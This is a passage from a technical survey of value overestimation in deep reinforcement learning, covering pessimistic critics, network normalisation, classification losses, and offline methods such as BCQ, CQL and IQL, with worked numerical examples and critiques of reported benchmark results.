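Truncation also penalises randomness unrelated to estimation error. An action that pays 0 or 10 with equal chance is worth 5, but removing the highest atoms from a perfectly accurate prediction puts its value below 5. The agent may then prefer a safe action worth slightly less than 5. Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that lowering the estimates for high-variance returns makes sense because high variance tends to inflate them, but they acknowledge that little is known about the connection.

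### What pessimism costs in exploration

Underestimation matters most for actions the agent has rarely tried. Suppose the critics estimate a familiar action at 7.1 and 6.9, and its true value is 7. For a rarely tried action with a true value of 8, they estimate 10 and 6. An agent that compares averages picks the rarely tried action (8 against 7), but one that compares minima stays with the familiar action (6.9 against 6) and so collects little of the data that would bring the critics closer together. Any $\beta$ above 0.53 has the same effect. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that actors avoid underestimated actions, but this avoidance also leaves the underestimates uncorrected.

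The effect is most direct in SAC, which uses the lower estimate to train both its actor and its critics. TD3 trains its actor on the first critic, while REDQ and TQC train theirs on the average of all critics, so pessimism affects these actors only through the targets used to train the critics.

Lan and colleagues built a small task in which either overestimating or underestimating values can help. From the starting state, moving right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Moving left leads to a second state with eight actions, each of which ends the episode with a random reward. These rewards range from 1 below their mean to 1 above it. The agent takes a random action 10% of the time.

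When the mean reward was positive, going left was best, and Q-learning found this fastest because it overestimated the second state and kept going there. Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. Maxmin made progress towards the best policy with two to eight critics, but more slowly than Q-learning. When the mean was negative, all the methods learned to go right, but double Q-learning was fastest and Q-learning wasted time going left. The plots show averages over 5,000 runs for means of +0.1 and −0.1, although the paper's text gives +1 and −1.

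Double Q-learning's failure is a little surprising, because all eight actions have the same true value and choosing one over another should not reduce the expected reward. It may fail because the agent stops collecting data on an action after a few unlucky rewards, so the action's estimated value stays too low.

How much pessimism reduces exploration on larger tasks is less certain, because the benchmark comparisons measure returns, not how much of the environment each agent explores. Hussing and colleagues found that a single critic did better than the minimum of two on a hopping task. This is consistent with excessive pessimism but does not show that reduced exploration was the reason.

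### Adjusting pessimism during training

Since the best setting differs between tasks, several methods adjust it as the agent learns. In 2021, Kuznetsov and colleagues measured the critic's average bias from recent episodes (see the section on measurement). Their method made the agent slightly more pessimistic when the estimates were too high and slightly less pessimistic when they were too low. The same rule adjusted the number of atoms dropped in TQC, the weight on the minimum in WD3 and the number of critics in Maxmin.

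They compared one adaptive run with a search over fixed settings. Adaptive TQC beat the average fixed setting on every robot and usually came close to the best one. To match adaptive TQC, a researcher would have had to try about two fixed settings on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, three on Hopper, four on Humanoid and more than six on Ant, training a new agent for each.

The rule corrects only the average bias, so it cannot make the agent more pessimistic in some states and less in others, even when the errors in those states have opposite signs. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that this limit explains the poor returns on Walker2d and *Pixelcopter* mentioned in the section on measurement. On Walker2d, the rule moved WD3's weight to a worse value, and WD3 earned higher returns with fixed weights of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 than with the adaptive one. In *Pixelcopter*, fixed versions of Maxmin with four,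 six or eight critics all outscored the adaptive version.

An agent can instead adjust its pessimism according to its returns. TOP does this with a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and favours those that have worked well. The bandit learns from only one return per episode, so it can compare only a few levels of pessimism. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a bandit also failed to find the moderate pessimism that suited two walking robots, because an immediate rise in returns was a poor guide to how quickly the agent would learn. The paper's own method estimates the current bias after every update, and did better than TOP's procedure in a comparison on three DeepMind Control tasks.

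### Critic disagreement as an extra penalty

Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, subtract a further penalty from the minimum:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\big(\min_i Q_i - \alpha\,\sigma_Q\big)$$

Another method subtracts $\alpha\,\sigma_Q$ from the minimum, where $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates. It is presented as an improvement on the minimum alone, which is described as a fixed pessimistic bias that does not depend on how much the critics agree. With two critics, however, the minimum already equals their mean minus their standard deviation, $\mu_Q - \sigma_Q$, so the new target is $\mu_Q - (1+\alpha)\,\sigma_Q$. For estimates of 10 and 6, $\alpha = 0.2$ lowers the target from 6 to 5.6. The method therefore adds more of the same kind of pessimism. It requires almost no extra computation,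 but $\alpha$ still needs tuning.

Soffair and Katz added the penalty to TD3 and SAC on six simulated robot tasks, with five seeds each. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the best of four settings, average scores were 18.5% higher than TD3's and 18.8% higher than SAC's. They also applied the penalty to learning from a fixed dataset, covered in a later section, where pessimism has a different role because no new data can correct the values.

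More than half of the gain over TD3 comes from Ant, where the average score rose from 3,800 to 6,400. Without Ant, the average gain is about 9%. TD3's scores on Ant had a standard deviation of 4,100, larger than their mean, which suggests that some of the five runs failed almost completely. With the penalty, the standard deviation was 520. The penalty may have prevented those failures, which would be valuable, but if TD3 failed in 40% of runs, five new runs would all succeed about 8% of the time even without the penalty.

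The results with SAC make a general benefit less likely. On Ant, all four settings of $\alpha$ scored below ordinary SAC, and $\alpha = 0.2$ lowered the average from 6,300 to 4,500. On Humanoid, SAC's score of 6,500 fell to 3,700 with $\alpha = 0.1$ but rose to 6,600 with $\alpha = 0.2$. This pattern looks more like chance than an effect of pessimism.

Soffair and Katz also averaged the best score from each run, which favours agents whose performance fluctuates. They judged significance by averaging p-values across tasks, which is not a standard test, and even then the 18.5% gain over TD3 was not significant. Rerunning both versions on Ant with 30 new seeds and counting the failures would give a much clearer answer.

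## Constraining the value network: normalisation, regularisation and classification losses

Double Q-learning, taking the minimum over several critics, and adjustable pessimism all change the learning target. Another group of methods keeps the target and limits what the value network can output, or how sharply its output can change. Most of these methods come from supervised learning, but they also reduce overestimation in value learning. In one large comparison, they did so more effectively than the methods designed for that purpose.

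### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales the outputs of a hidden layer, separately for each input. If the layer has $d$ neurons with outputs $h_1, \dots, h_d$, whose mean is $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it replaces each output with

$$\text{LN}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + b_i.$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network learns the gains $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$, which usually start at 1 and 0. For example, outputs of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a variance of 3.5, so they become −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Outputs of 10, 20, 30 and 60 become the same four numbers.

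This limits the value that a final linear layer can compute. By the definition of variance, the squared deviations from the mean add up to $d\sigma^2$. Dividing them by $\sigma^2 + \epsilon$ leaves a total of at most $d$, so the vector of normalised features has a length of at most $\sqrt{d}$. A weighted sum cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so with gains of 1 and offsets of 0,

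$$|w^\top \text{LN}(h)| \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|w\|.$$

With 256 neurons, the limit is 16 times the length of $w$. A ReLU between the normalisation and the final layer cannot lengthen the feature vector, so the limit still holds. Hussing and colleagues scale the features to unit length, which gives the same kind of limit without the factor $\sqrt{d}$.

The limit matters most for actions that are missing from the replay buffer. Suppose such an action makes every output of the last hidden layer ten times as large. Without layer normalisation, the critic's estimate also becomes ten times as large (ignoring constant terms), and training pushes the actor towards that action. With layer normalisation, the estimate stays almost the same. But the final weights and the gains can still grow, so layer normalisation sets no fixed cap on values.

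### Batch, spectral and weight normalisation

Batch normalisation applies the same formula to one neuron at a time, using the mean and variance of its output over a batch of inputs. When the agent acts and there is no batch, the network uses running averages from training. This keeps typical features at a standard size but does not limit unusual ones. If a neuron's running mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, an output of 50 stays at 50.

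Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If a matrix triples lengths in one direction and halves them in another, the normalised matrix preserves lengths in the first direction and shrinks them to a sixth in the second. If neither the layers nor the activations between them stretch distances, the critic must assign similar values to similar actions. This removes the narrow peaks that an actor could exploit. However, it limits only how steep the critic is, so constant terms can still raise all its values together.

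In recent agents, weight normalisation rescales each neuron's weights to a vector of length 1 after every update. Fixed lengths prevent the slowdown in learning that growing weights cause in networks with normalisation layers. They also limit how steeply the network's output can change, because a layer cannot stretch a vector by more than the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This limit is loose, since a layer of 512 neurons with unit-length weights could still stretch a vector by a factor of $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$, and two such layers by a factor of 512.

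### Classification over value bins

In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) replaced the critic's squared-error loss with a classification loss and tested the change on Atari games, chess, the word game Wordle and robotic manipulation. The critic outputs a probability $p_i$ for each of several fixed values $z_i$, called bins, rather than a single number. Its estimate is the probability-weighted average of the bins, $Q = \sum_i z_i p_i$.

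Suppose the bins are at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the target is 7.4. The target is 70% of the way from 6 to 8, so the bin at 8 gets a probability of 0.7 and the bin at 6 gets 0.3. Their average is $0.3 \times 6 + 0.7 \times 8 = 7.4$. Training then reduces the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_i \hat p_i \log p_i,$$

where $\hat p_i$ are the target probabilities. This is the usual loss for image classifiers.

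Many recent critics convert a whole distribution, instead of a single number, into target probabilities over the bins. Suppose the delayed critic gives the next state equal chances of being worth 4 or 10, the reward is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The two outcomes become 4.6 and 10. Since 4.6 lies between the bins at 4 and 6, its probability is split between them, and the target probabilities are 0.35 at 4, 0.15 at 6 and 0.5 at 10. The mean of this distribution is 7.3, the same as the ordinary target.

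Classification makes the size of each update less dependent on the size of the error. With a squared error loss, an error of 1,000 produces 1,000 times the gradient of an error of 1. With cross-entropy, the gradient for the network's raw output in bin $i$ is $p_i - \hat p_i$, which lies between −1 and 1. The estimate also cannot leave the range of the bins, so it cannot exceed 10 in this example. If the bins match the possible returns, this rules out soft divergence, but the critic can still overestimate within the range, for example by estimating 9 for an action worth 3. The range also has to fit the task, because a correct target of 14 would be cut to 10.

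### Sixty-four combinations compared

In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) compared general regularisers with methods aimed at overestimation. They built 64 versions of SAC by choosing at most one option from each of three groups.

| Group | Options |
|---|---|
| Pessimism in the critic | Clipped double Q-learning (the minimum of two critics); TOP, which picks its pessimism with a bandit; GPL, which adjusts it to the estimated bias |
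| Network regularisation | Layer normalisation; spectral normalisation; weight decay |
| Protection of plasticity | Periodic resets; concatenated ReLU, which keeps the positive and negative parts of each neuron's output; SAM, an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss |

Each version was trained on seven DeepMind Control tasks and seven Meta-World tasks, at 2 and 16 updates per step, with ten seeds, for a total of 17,920 runs. The network regularisers were applied only to the critic, and spectral normalisation only to its last hidden layer.

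The general methods, network regularisation and resets, raised returns more than pessimism did, and adding pessimism to an agent that already used one of them often made the agent perform worse. GPL did worst of the three pessimistic methods, while TOP was an exception that helped on DeepMind Control. Layer and spectral normalisation also reduced measured overestimation more than the pessimistic methods did. Resets reduced it too, although their purpose is to restore plasticity.

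The best regulariser depended on the benchmark. Layer normalisation ranked first on DeepMind Control and was essential for the simulated dog tasks. With layer normalisation and resets at 16 updates per step, SAC came close to a model-based agent on those tasks after 4 million steps. But layer normalisation did very poorly on Meta-World. Spectral normalisation was among the best choices there at 16 updates per step, though not at 2. Nauman and colleagues consider it the safer option across varied tasks. At 16 updates per step, the critic's gradients were orders of magnitude larger on Meta-World than on DeepMind Control. Weight decay achieved little alone but worked well with resets, which were the most reliable single method at 16 updates per step.

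Clipped double Q-learning is part of most modern actor-critic agents, yet it clearly lowered returns on several Meta-World tasks. It also harmed performance on the DeepMind Control hopping task, and neither resets nor layer normalisation fixed this. One plausible reason for the Meta-World results is that the critics underestimated about as often as they overestimated in most of those tasks, whereas on DeepMind Control they mostly overestimated. Extra pessimism would then push many Meta-World estimates further below the true values, but the study did not test this explanation.

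Across all runs except those on the dog tasks, overestimation had the strongest correlation with return, and the correlation was negative. On the dog tasks, the size of the critic's gradients predicted return better. Nauman and colleagues suggest that overestimation predicts performance only once more basic failures are under control. The correlations pool agents with different regularisers and both update ratios, so they cannot show that inflated values caused the low returns.

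The study used each method's settings from its original paper without retuning them in combination, which may have disadvantaged some methods. It also covered only SAC, mostly with joint positions and similar measurements as input. In a small test with images, using three seeds and one update per step, layer normalisation raised the return on the hopping task from 75 to 116 but lowered it on a two-link swinging arm from 173 to 88. The benefits therefore may not carry over to agents that learn from images.

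### Training without a target network

The delayed copy of the value network in DQN and SAC slows learning because the targets lag behind the current estimates. CrossQ and PQN remove this copy and rely on normalisation for stability.

An early version of *CrossQ* (2019) tested ordinary batch and layer normalisation in off-policy agents and found little benefit and often substantial harm. Batch normalisation seems to perform poorly because the critic's inputs differ between the estimates, which use actions from the replay buffer, and the targets, which use actions the current actor would take.

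Suppose a feature averages 2 for the recorded actions and 5 for the actor's actions, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. If the critic normalises the two batches separately, a feature of 5 becomes 3 in the estimate and 0 in the target, so the same state and action get two different values. CrossQ joins the batches before passing them through the current critic. The joint mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.8, so a feature of 5 becomes 0.83 in both the estimate and the target. As *Exploring the robustness of TractOracle methods in RL-based tractography* (2025) explains, CrossQ drops the delayed copy of the critic because the copy's separate weights and running averages would bring the mismatch back.

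The two-state example from the section on divergence illustrates why this can be stable. The states had features 1 and 2, so their values were $w$ and $2w$, and each update on the first state made $w$ grow by 8%. Normalising the two features jointly turns them into −1 and +1, so the values become $-w$ and $w$. The first state's target is then $0.9w$ and its TD error is $1.9w$. Because its gradient is now −1, the update lowers $w$ by $0.1 \times 1.9w$, or 19%, and $w$ shrinks to zero without a delayed copy. The example has only two states, and the convergence analysis in *CrossQ* likewise covers only linear functions.

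CrossQ learned quickly on the standard MuJoCo robots, such as HalfCheetah and Ant, but *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) reports that it was difficult to tune on DeepMind Control. Adding weight normalisation made it stable there and allowed more updates per step.

PQN is a simplified DQN, which Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, designed to run entirely on a graphics processor. According to *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), it differs from DQN in these ways:

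- It collects data from many copies of the game at once and has no replay buffer.
- It places layer normalisation before each ReLU.
- Its targets average over returns of many lengths, with a parameter $\lambda$ that runs from 0 (one reward, then an estimate) to 1 (the full return).
- It has no target network.

Layer normalisation helps because it gives all feature vectors nearly the same length, $\sqrt{d}$, if the gains are 1 and no ReLU follows. An update of the final weights with learning rate $\eta$ and TD error $\delta$ then changes the estimate for $s$ by $\eta\delta d$. The next state's value changes by $\eta\delta$ times the dot product of the two feature vectors, which is at most $d$, so the target changes by at most $\gamma\eta\delta d$. The estimate therefore always catches up with its target, whereas in the two-state example the target moved faster.

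This argument covers only one transition and fixed features. When several transitions occur in unfavourable proportions, training can diverge even if the features have equal length. Gallici and colleagues give a fuller analysis, in which layer normalisation and a penalty on large weights together provide stability.

PQN reportedly trains 50 times faster on Atari than the traditional DQN setup and uses 26 gigabytes less memory. The speed comes mainly from running games in parallel on the graphics processor, so it is not evidence of stability. PQN's design also avoids much of the risk of instability, because its data are nearly on-policy and its returns are longer. CrossQ is a harder test of learning without a target network, since it keeps a replay buffer of old data.

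### SimbaV2: fixed lengths throughout the network

Even with layer normalisation, the weights can grow, which widens the differences in learning speed between layers. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) introduces SimbaV2, a network designed to prevent this. It builds on an earlier design, Simba, which used layer normalisation and weight decay. Both networks are normally trained with SAC.

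1. It scales all hidden feature vectors to length 1, and the weight vectors too after every update. Small learned factors restore some freedom of scale.
2. It appends a constant of 3 to each input before scaling it to length 1. Without the constant, inputs of (1, 0) and (2, 0) would become identical.
3. It replaces the squared error with classification over bins.
4. It divides rewards by the standard deviation of recent returns, or by a larger number if the returns would otherwise fall outside the bins.

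The limit in step 4 keeps scaled returns from becoming too large when returns hardly vary, as when an agent balances a pole perfectly in every episode. Without the limit, dividing returns near 100 by a standard deviation of 2 would give scaled returns near 50, far outside bins that end at 5.

Lee and colleagues tested SimbaV2 on 57 control tasks for a million steps each, with two updates per step and the same settings for all tasks. The table compares SimbaV2 with Simba and three versions of SimbaV2 that each lack one component. MuJoCo scores are scaled so that TD3 scores 1, and scores for the other suites are on a scale of roughly 0 to 1.

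| Version | MuJoCo (5 tasks) | DeepMind Control, easy (21) | DeepMind Control, hard (7) | MyoSuite (10) | HumanoidBench (14) | All 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simba | 1.147 | 0.864 | 0.706 | 0.743 | 0.606 | 0.780 |
| SimbaV2 | 1.617 | 0.874 | 0.729 | 0.847 | 0.776 | 0.892 |
| Squared error instead of bins | 1.343 | 0.868 | 0.708 | 0.757 | 0.767 | 0.846 |
| No reward scaling | 1.395 | 0.852 | 0.712 | 0.840 | 0.735 | 0.852 |
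| Input not scaled to length 1 | 1.370 | 0.779 | 0.700 | 0.815 | 0.711 | 0.809 |

More than a third of SimbaV2's overall gain comes from the five MuJoCo robots, whose scores can exceed 1. Much of that gain disappears when either the bins or reward scaling is removed, so it is weak evidence about normalisation. On MyoSuite, which simulates muscles and bones, most of the gain depends on the bins. On HumanoidBench, removing the bins has almost no effect, while removing reward scaling reduces the gain by about a quarter. Fixed lengths are the most likely explanation for the rest. The versions with a missing component had only three seeds, and their 95% intervals for the overall score are mostly about ±0.06, so only the larger differences are reliable.

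On the hardest tasks, the lengths of Simba's features, weights and gradients fluctuated and drifted apart between layers, while SimbaV2's stayed steady. SimbaV2 also kept improving as the number of updates per step rose from 1 to 8, reaching a score of 0.911 over all tasks, and resets made it slightly worse. Simba levelled off at one or two updates per step unless it had resets. When Lee and colleagues kept the bins and reward scaling but removed the fixed lengths, the agent no longer improved with more updates per step. This is the clearest sign that normalisation itself lets the agent reuse its data more heavily.

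Larger critics improved both Simba and SimbaV2 on the hard DeepMind Control tasks. On the hard HumanoidBench tasks, Simba stopped improving as its critic grew, while SimbaV2 kept improving up to a critic size of 17.8 million weights. The two performed about equally on the HumanoidBench tasks at the smallest size, so part of SimbaV2's benefit appears only when the critic is large.

### FlashSAC: more data and fewer updates

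*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these constraints in an agent for fast robot simulators. It uses batch normalisation before each activation, joint batches as in CrossQ, unit-length weights, and value bins with reward scaling. After the last hidden block, it divides the features by their root mean square, which limits them as layer normalisation does. It still uses the minimum of two critics' estimates.

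FlashSAC's training setup changed as much as its network did. It runs 1,024 simulated robots at once, stores 10 million transitions and has 2.5 million weights, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 million in typical agents of this kind. It makes two updates, each on 2,048 transitions, for every 1,024 new transitions. On average, the agent therefore draws each transition about four times, whereas SAC with one update per step and batches of 256 draws it about 256 times. This low reuse should by itself prevent much of the damage that high update ratios cause.

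Kim and colleagues tested the agent on more than 60 tasks in ten simulators. It roughly matched PPO on simple grippers and four-legged robots and clearly beat it on robot hands and humanoids, although PPO had four times as many environment steps. Policies for a real humanoid robot learned to walk on flat ground after about 20 minutes of simulated training, compared with 3 hours for PPO, and to climb stairs after about 4 hours, compared with nearly 20.

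One study started from an ordinary critic and added one component at a time on four tasks to test what the network's constraints contribute. Performance improved along the way, the lengths of the features, weights and gradients stopped growing, and the loss became better conditioned, meaning it curved more evenly in different directions. Unit-length weights were added last and brought only a modest gain. But each component's apparent contribution depends on its place in the order, so weight normalisation might have mattered more without the four additions before it.

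Separate experiments showed that larger batches, larger networks and fewer updates all sped up learning in wall-clock time. FlashSAC's speed advantage therefore comes partly from its use of hardware, and normalisation makes the large network usable. Forty of the tasks test stability more directly because they used a single simulated robot, with one update per step on 512 transitions. FlashSAC still outperformed SimbaV2 and several other strong agents on these tasks.

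### WarpSAC: when the constraints stop helping

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WarpSAC*, asked whether an agent with abundant data still needs all of this. They varied three parts of FlashSAC while keeping the rest of its network:

- whether each update rescales the weights to a fixed length;
- whether targets use the minimum of two critics or a single critic;
- whether the agent draws recent transitions more often than old ones.

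A new transition has a weight of 1 in the draw, and this falls steadily with age to a minimum of 0.1.

With a single simulated robot and little data, fixed-length weights gave the best final return on three of the four tasks in the main comparison. With 1,024 robots in parallel, removing this constraint often worked as well or better. The difference was largest in small networks, where fixed-length weights sharply reduced performance on two humanoid tasks. It narrowed when the network had a second block. A single critic was best on a set of manipulation tasks but less consistent for a humanoid on rough ground.

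Wu and colleagues conclude that constraints protect against errors in poorly covered states but hinder learning once the data cover those states well. The theory is reasonable, but the two settings also differed in their tasks, batch sizes and update ratios. A better test would vary only the number of parallel robots on one task. The results also do not suggest that normalisation is unnecessary when data are plentiful, because the agents without fixed-length weights kept the other normalisation layers.

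WarpSAC improves on FlashSAC's performance, averaged over training, by 4.5% on nine tasks with little data and by 23.1% on fourteen tasks with abundant data. The version for little data differs from FlashSAC only in sampling recent transitions more often, so its gain does not come from changing the constraints on the network. In small networks, this change alone raised the return on a humanoid running task from 210 to 467. The version for abundant data changes all three parts at once, so its rise from 19.8% to 96.4% success on a task where a humanoid carries a box cannot be credited to removing constraints alone.

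### Constraints that changed the critic but not the return

A regulariser can change the critic as intended without improving the agent. *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Garbers, 2026) penalised critics whose weight matrices spread their singular values evenly over many directions. With TD3 on a pendulum task, the strongest penalty lowered the measure of spread from 2.23 to 1.76, but the average return was −1,334 at every strength. On Walker2d, the measure fell from 2.82 to 2.57 and the return fell from −7 to −11.

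On HalfCheetah, agents trained with the weakest penalty had the best average return, −712 compared with −789 without a penalty, but that penalty barely changed the spread, and each average covers only two seeds. Fujimoto and colleagues' TD3 reached about 9,500 on an earlier version of the same robot, so these agents had learned almost nothing. The experiment shows that the penalty works on the critic, but not how it would affect a competent agent.

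Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, had more success with a different constraint. They froze the random initial weights in the critic's hidden blocks and trained only a low-rank correction, which can change each matrix in a limited number of directions. In a 15-state chain, this made the critic less accurate when it learned from the true values but more accurate when it bootstrapped from off-policy data, so the constraint helped with a problem specific to bootstrapping. It also raised average returns in SimbaV2 and two other agents, with five seeds per task.

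The critic's error still did not reliably predict the return. On a running task with the simulated dog, the low-rank critic had the lowest TD error on held-out transitions and the highest average return. With a humanoid on rough ground, it again had the highest average return, but another critic had a lower held-out error. Choosing a regulariser by held-out TD error, as Li et al. did, would have led to a different critic on the humanoid task.

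## Learning from a fixed dataset, where value errors go uncorrected

An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset of transitions that a human operator or another policy recorded, and it never acts in the environment during training. This is useful where an untrained agent's behaviour would be dangerous or expensive, as in healthcare or driving. DQN, DDPG and SAC can in principle all learn this way, because a fixed dataset is a replay buffer that has stopped growing, but they often fail in practice. An agent that can act will eventually take an action it overrates and record a worse result than it predicted, whereas an offline agent cannot collect the data that would correct its estimate.

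### A value the network invents

Suppose a robot is always in the same state and chooses a torque of 0, 1 or 2 at each step. In the data, torque 0 gives a reward of 0 and torque 1 gives a reward of 1. Torque 2 never occurs in the data, and its true reward is 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy always applies torque 1, which gives a discounted return of 10.

Let the critic be a straight line in the torque. It then has to value torque 2 at $2Q(1) - Q(0)$, which is above its value for torque 1. The maximum in every target is therefore $Q(2)$, so the targets for the recorded torques are $0.9\,Q(2)$ and $1 + 0.9\,Q(2)$, and

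$$Q(2) = 2\,\big(1 + 0.9\,Q(2)\big) - 0.9\,Q(2) = 2 + 0.9\,Q(2).$$

The solution is $Q(2) = 20$. The recorded torques get values of 18 and 19, although they are worth 9 and 10. The agent applies torque 2 forever, expects a return of 20 and gets 0. The TD error on every recorded transition is zero, so the training loss does not reveal the error. If the agent could act, its first try of torque 2 would produce a target of 18 instead of 20, and further tries would keep lowering the estimate.

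*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named this problem extrapolation error. The errors can be positive or negative, but maximising the estimates tends to select the positive ones, as it does with other noise.

### An agent that failed on another agent's data

Fujimoto and colleagues trained two DDPG agents side by side on Hopper for a million steps. Only the first agent acted, but both learned from the transitions it recorded. In all five runs the second agent performed much worse. Its value estimates diverged, while the first agent's stayed stable.

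The data were good enough to learn from, since the first agent learned from them. But they probably corrected only the first agent's mistakes. The two networks started from different random weights, so they overrated different actions. The first agent tried the actions it overrated and learned their actual value, while the actions the second agent overrated were never tried.

A new agent also did badly on more varied data, a million transitions that another agent had collected with a lot of random noise in its actions. When trained on expert data, the new agent soon moved to actions the expert had not taken, its values diverged and it failed to learn. DDPG did succeed on two very small tasks, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm, where only 5,000 random steps were enough to cover the task.

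### Keeping the policy near the data

Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), the remedy from the same paper, chooses only among actions that resemble recorded ones.

1. A generative model, trained to imitate the data, proposes ten actions for the current state.
2. A second network adjusts each proposal by at most $\Phi$ in either direction.
3. The agent takes the adjusted action with the highest estimated value.

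BCQ selects the next action in the learning target the same way, using a weighted average of two critics' estimates with most of the weight on the lower one. It imitates the data when it has a single proposal and $\Phi = 0$, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of proposals and $\Phi$ grow. On expert data, raising $\Phi$ lowered returns and made the values less stable.

In the torque example, limiting the maximum to recorded actions gives $Q(1) = 1 + 0.9\,Q(1) = 10$, the correct value. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a tabular version does at least as well as the data-collecting policy from any recorded state, provided the environment is deterministic and the data consist of complete trajectories. If outcomes were random, the method would still overestimate an action recorded once with a lucky result.

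TD3+BC achieves much the same with far less machinery. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept TD3, rescaled its inputs and added a behaviour cloning term, which rewards the actor for imitating the recorded action $a$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{mean of } |Q|}.$$

In TD3+BC, if the critic's estimate rises with slope $g$ near a recorded action $a$, the actor settles at $a + \lambda g/2$. Because $\lambda$ is proportional to $\alpha$, a larger $\alpha$ lets the actor move further from the data. TD3+BC matched the best offline agents then available in less than half the computing time.

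### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy free and changes the critic instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual squared TD error:

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - Q(s,a))^2\big].$$

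The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum. For the three torques, whose values are 18, 19 and 20, it equals 20.4. The two recorded actions have an average value of 18.5 if they are equally common. Reducing the difference between 20.4 and 18.5 lowers the value of torque 2 and raises the values of the other two.

The method gives a lower bound on the policy's average value in each recorded state, but not on the value of each action. To see why, take a table of values and let the penalty lower the actions of a fixed policy $\pi$. If $\pi_D(a)$ is an action's share of the data, each update sets

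$$Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_D(a)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose two actions each make up half the data, and the policy picks the first one 90% of the time. CQL then lowers the first action's value by $0.8\alpha$ and raises the second's by $0.8\alpha$. The policy's average value falls by $0.9 \times 0.8\alpha - 0.1 \times 0.8\alpha = 0.64\alpha$, even though the second action's value is above its target. If the state leads back to itself and $\gamma = 0.9$, bootstrapping increases the reduction to $6.4\alpha$.

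The bound holds only if the coefficient $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh sampling error and the policy changes slowly while it is still learning. Even then, the bound does not guarantee that the policy is good. For simplicity, the proof also assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in each recorded state, so it does not directly cover actions that are entirely absent. Kumar and colleagues extended the result to linear functions and some neural networks, but left a rigorous analysis of deep networks open.

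Subtracting the true return from the predicted value on three Hopper datasets tested whether the bound held in practice. BEAR, an earlier method, keeps the policy near the data.

| Source of the data | CQL | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained and expert policies | −43 | +3.7 million | +24,000 | +66 |
| Mixture of policies | −11 | +15 million | +2,500 | +1,400 |
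| One partly trained policy | −7 | +26 trillion | +885,000 | +4 |

Taking the minimum over critics works well online but fell far short here, probably because critics trained on the same data can all extrapolate in the same direction. Fujimoto and colleagues had found a related weakness when they trained a policy to choose the actions on which four or ten critics agreed most. The values became stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ.

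Averaged over four seeds, CQL's advantage in score was largest on mixed data. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is expert play, it scored 91 on a mixture of random and expert data for Walker2d, and no other method exceeded 3. On data from a single policy, it was roughly level with the best alternatives. The penalty may not fully explain CQL's scores, because Fujimoto and Gu found that they dropped sharply on many tasks without its other changes to SAC, such as a different network and a period of pure imitation at the start.

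### Learning without asking about unseen actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates an unseen action while it trains. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, trained a state value $V$ alongside the critic, using two losses:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u < 0)|\,u^2\,\big], \quad u = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big].$$

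The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. The resulting $V$ is called an expectile. With $\tau = 0.5$, underestimates and overestimates count equally, and $V$ becomes the average value of the recorded actions. With $\tau = 0.9$, underestimates count nine times as much, which pulls $V$ towards the value of the best recorded action.

If the data contain torques 0 and 1 equally often, $V$ converges to $10\tau$. This is 5 for $\tau = 0.5, the true value of the policy that collected the data, and 9 for $\tau = 0.9$. It approaches the correct maximum of 10 as $\tau$ approaches 1. The critic averages over random next states before $V$ gives more weight to the better actions, so a lucky transition does not make an action look better than it is.

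The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving each one a weight of $e^{\beta(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$. In the example, the policy chooses torque 1 about 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$, and almost always chooses it with $\beta = 10$. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10, so this step depends on the scale of the values.

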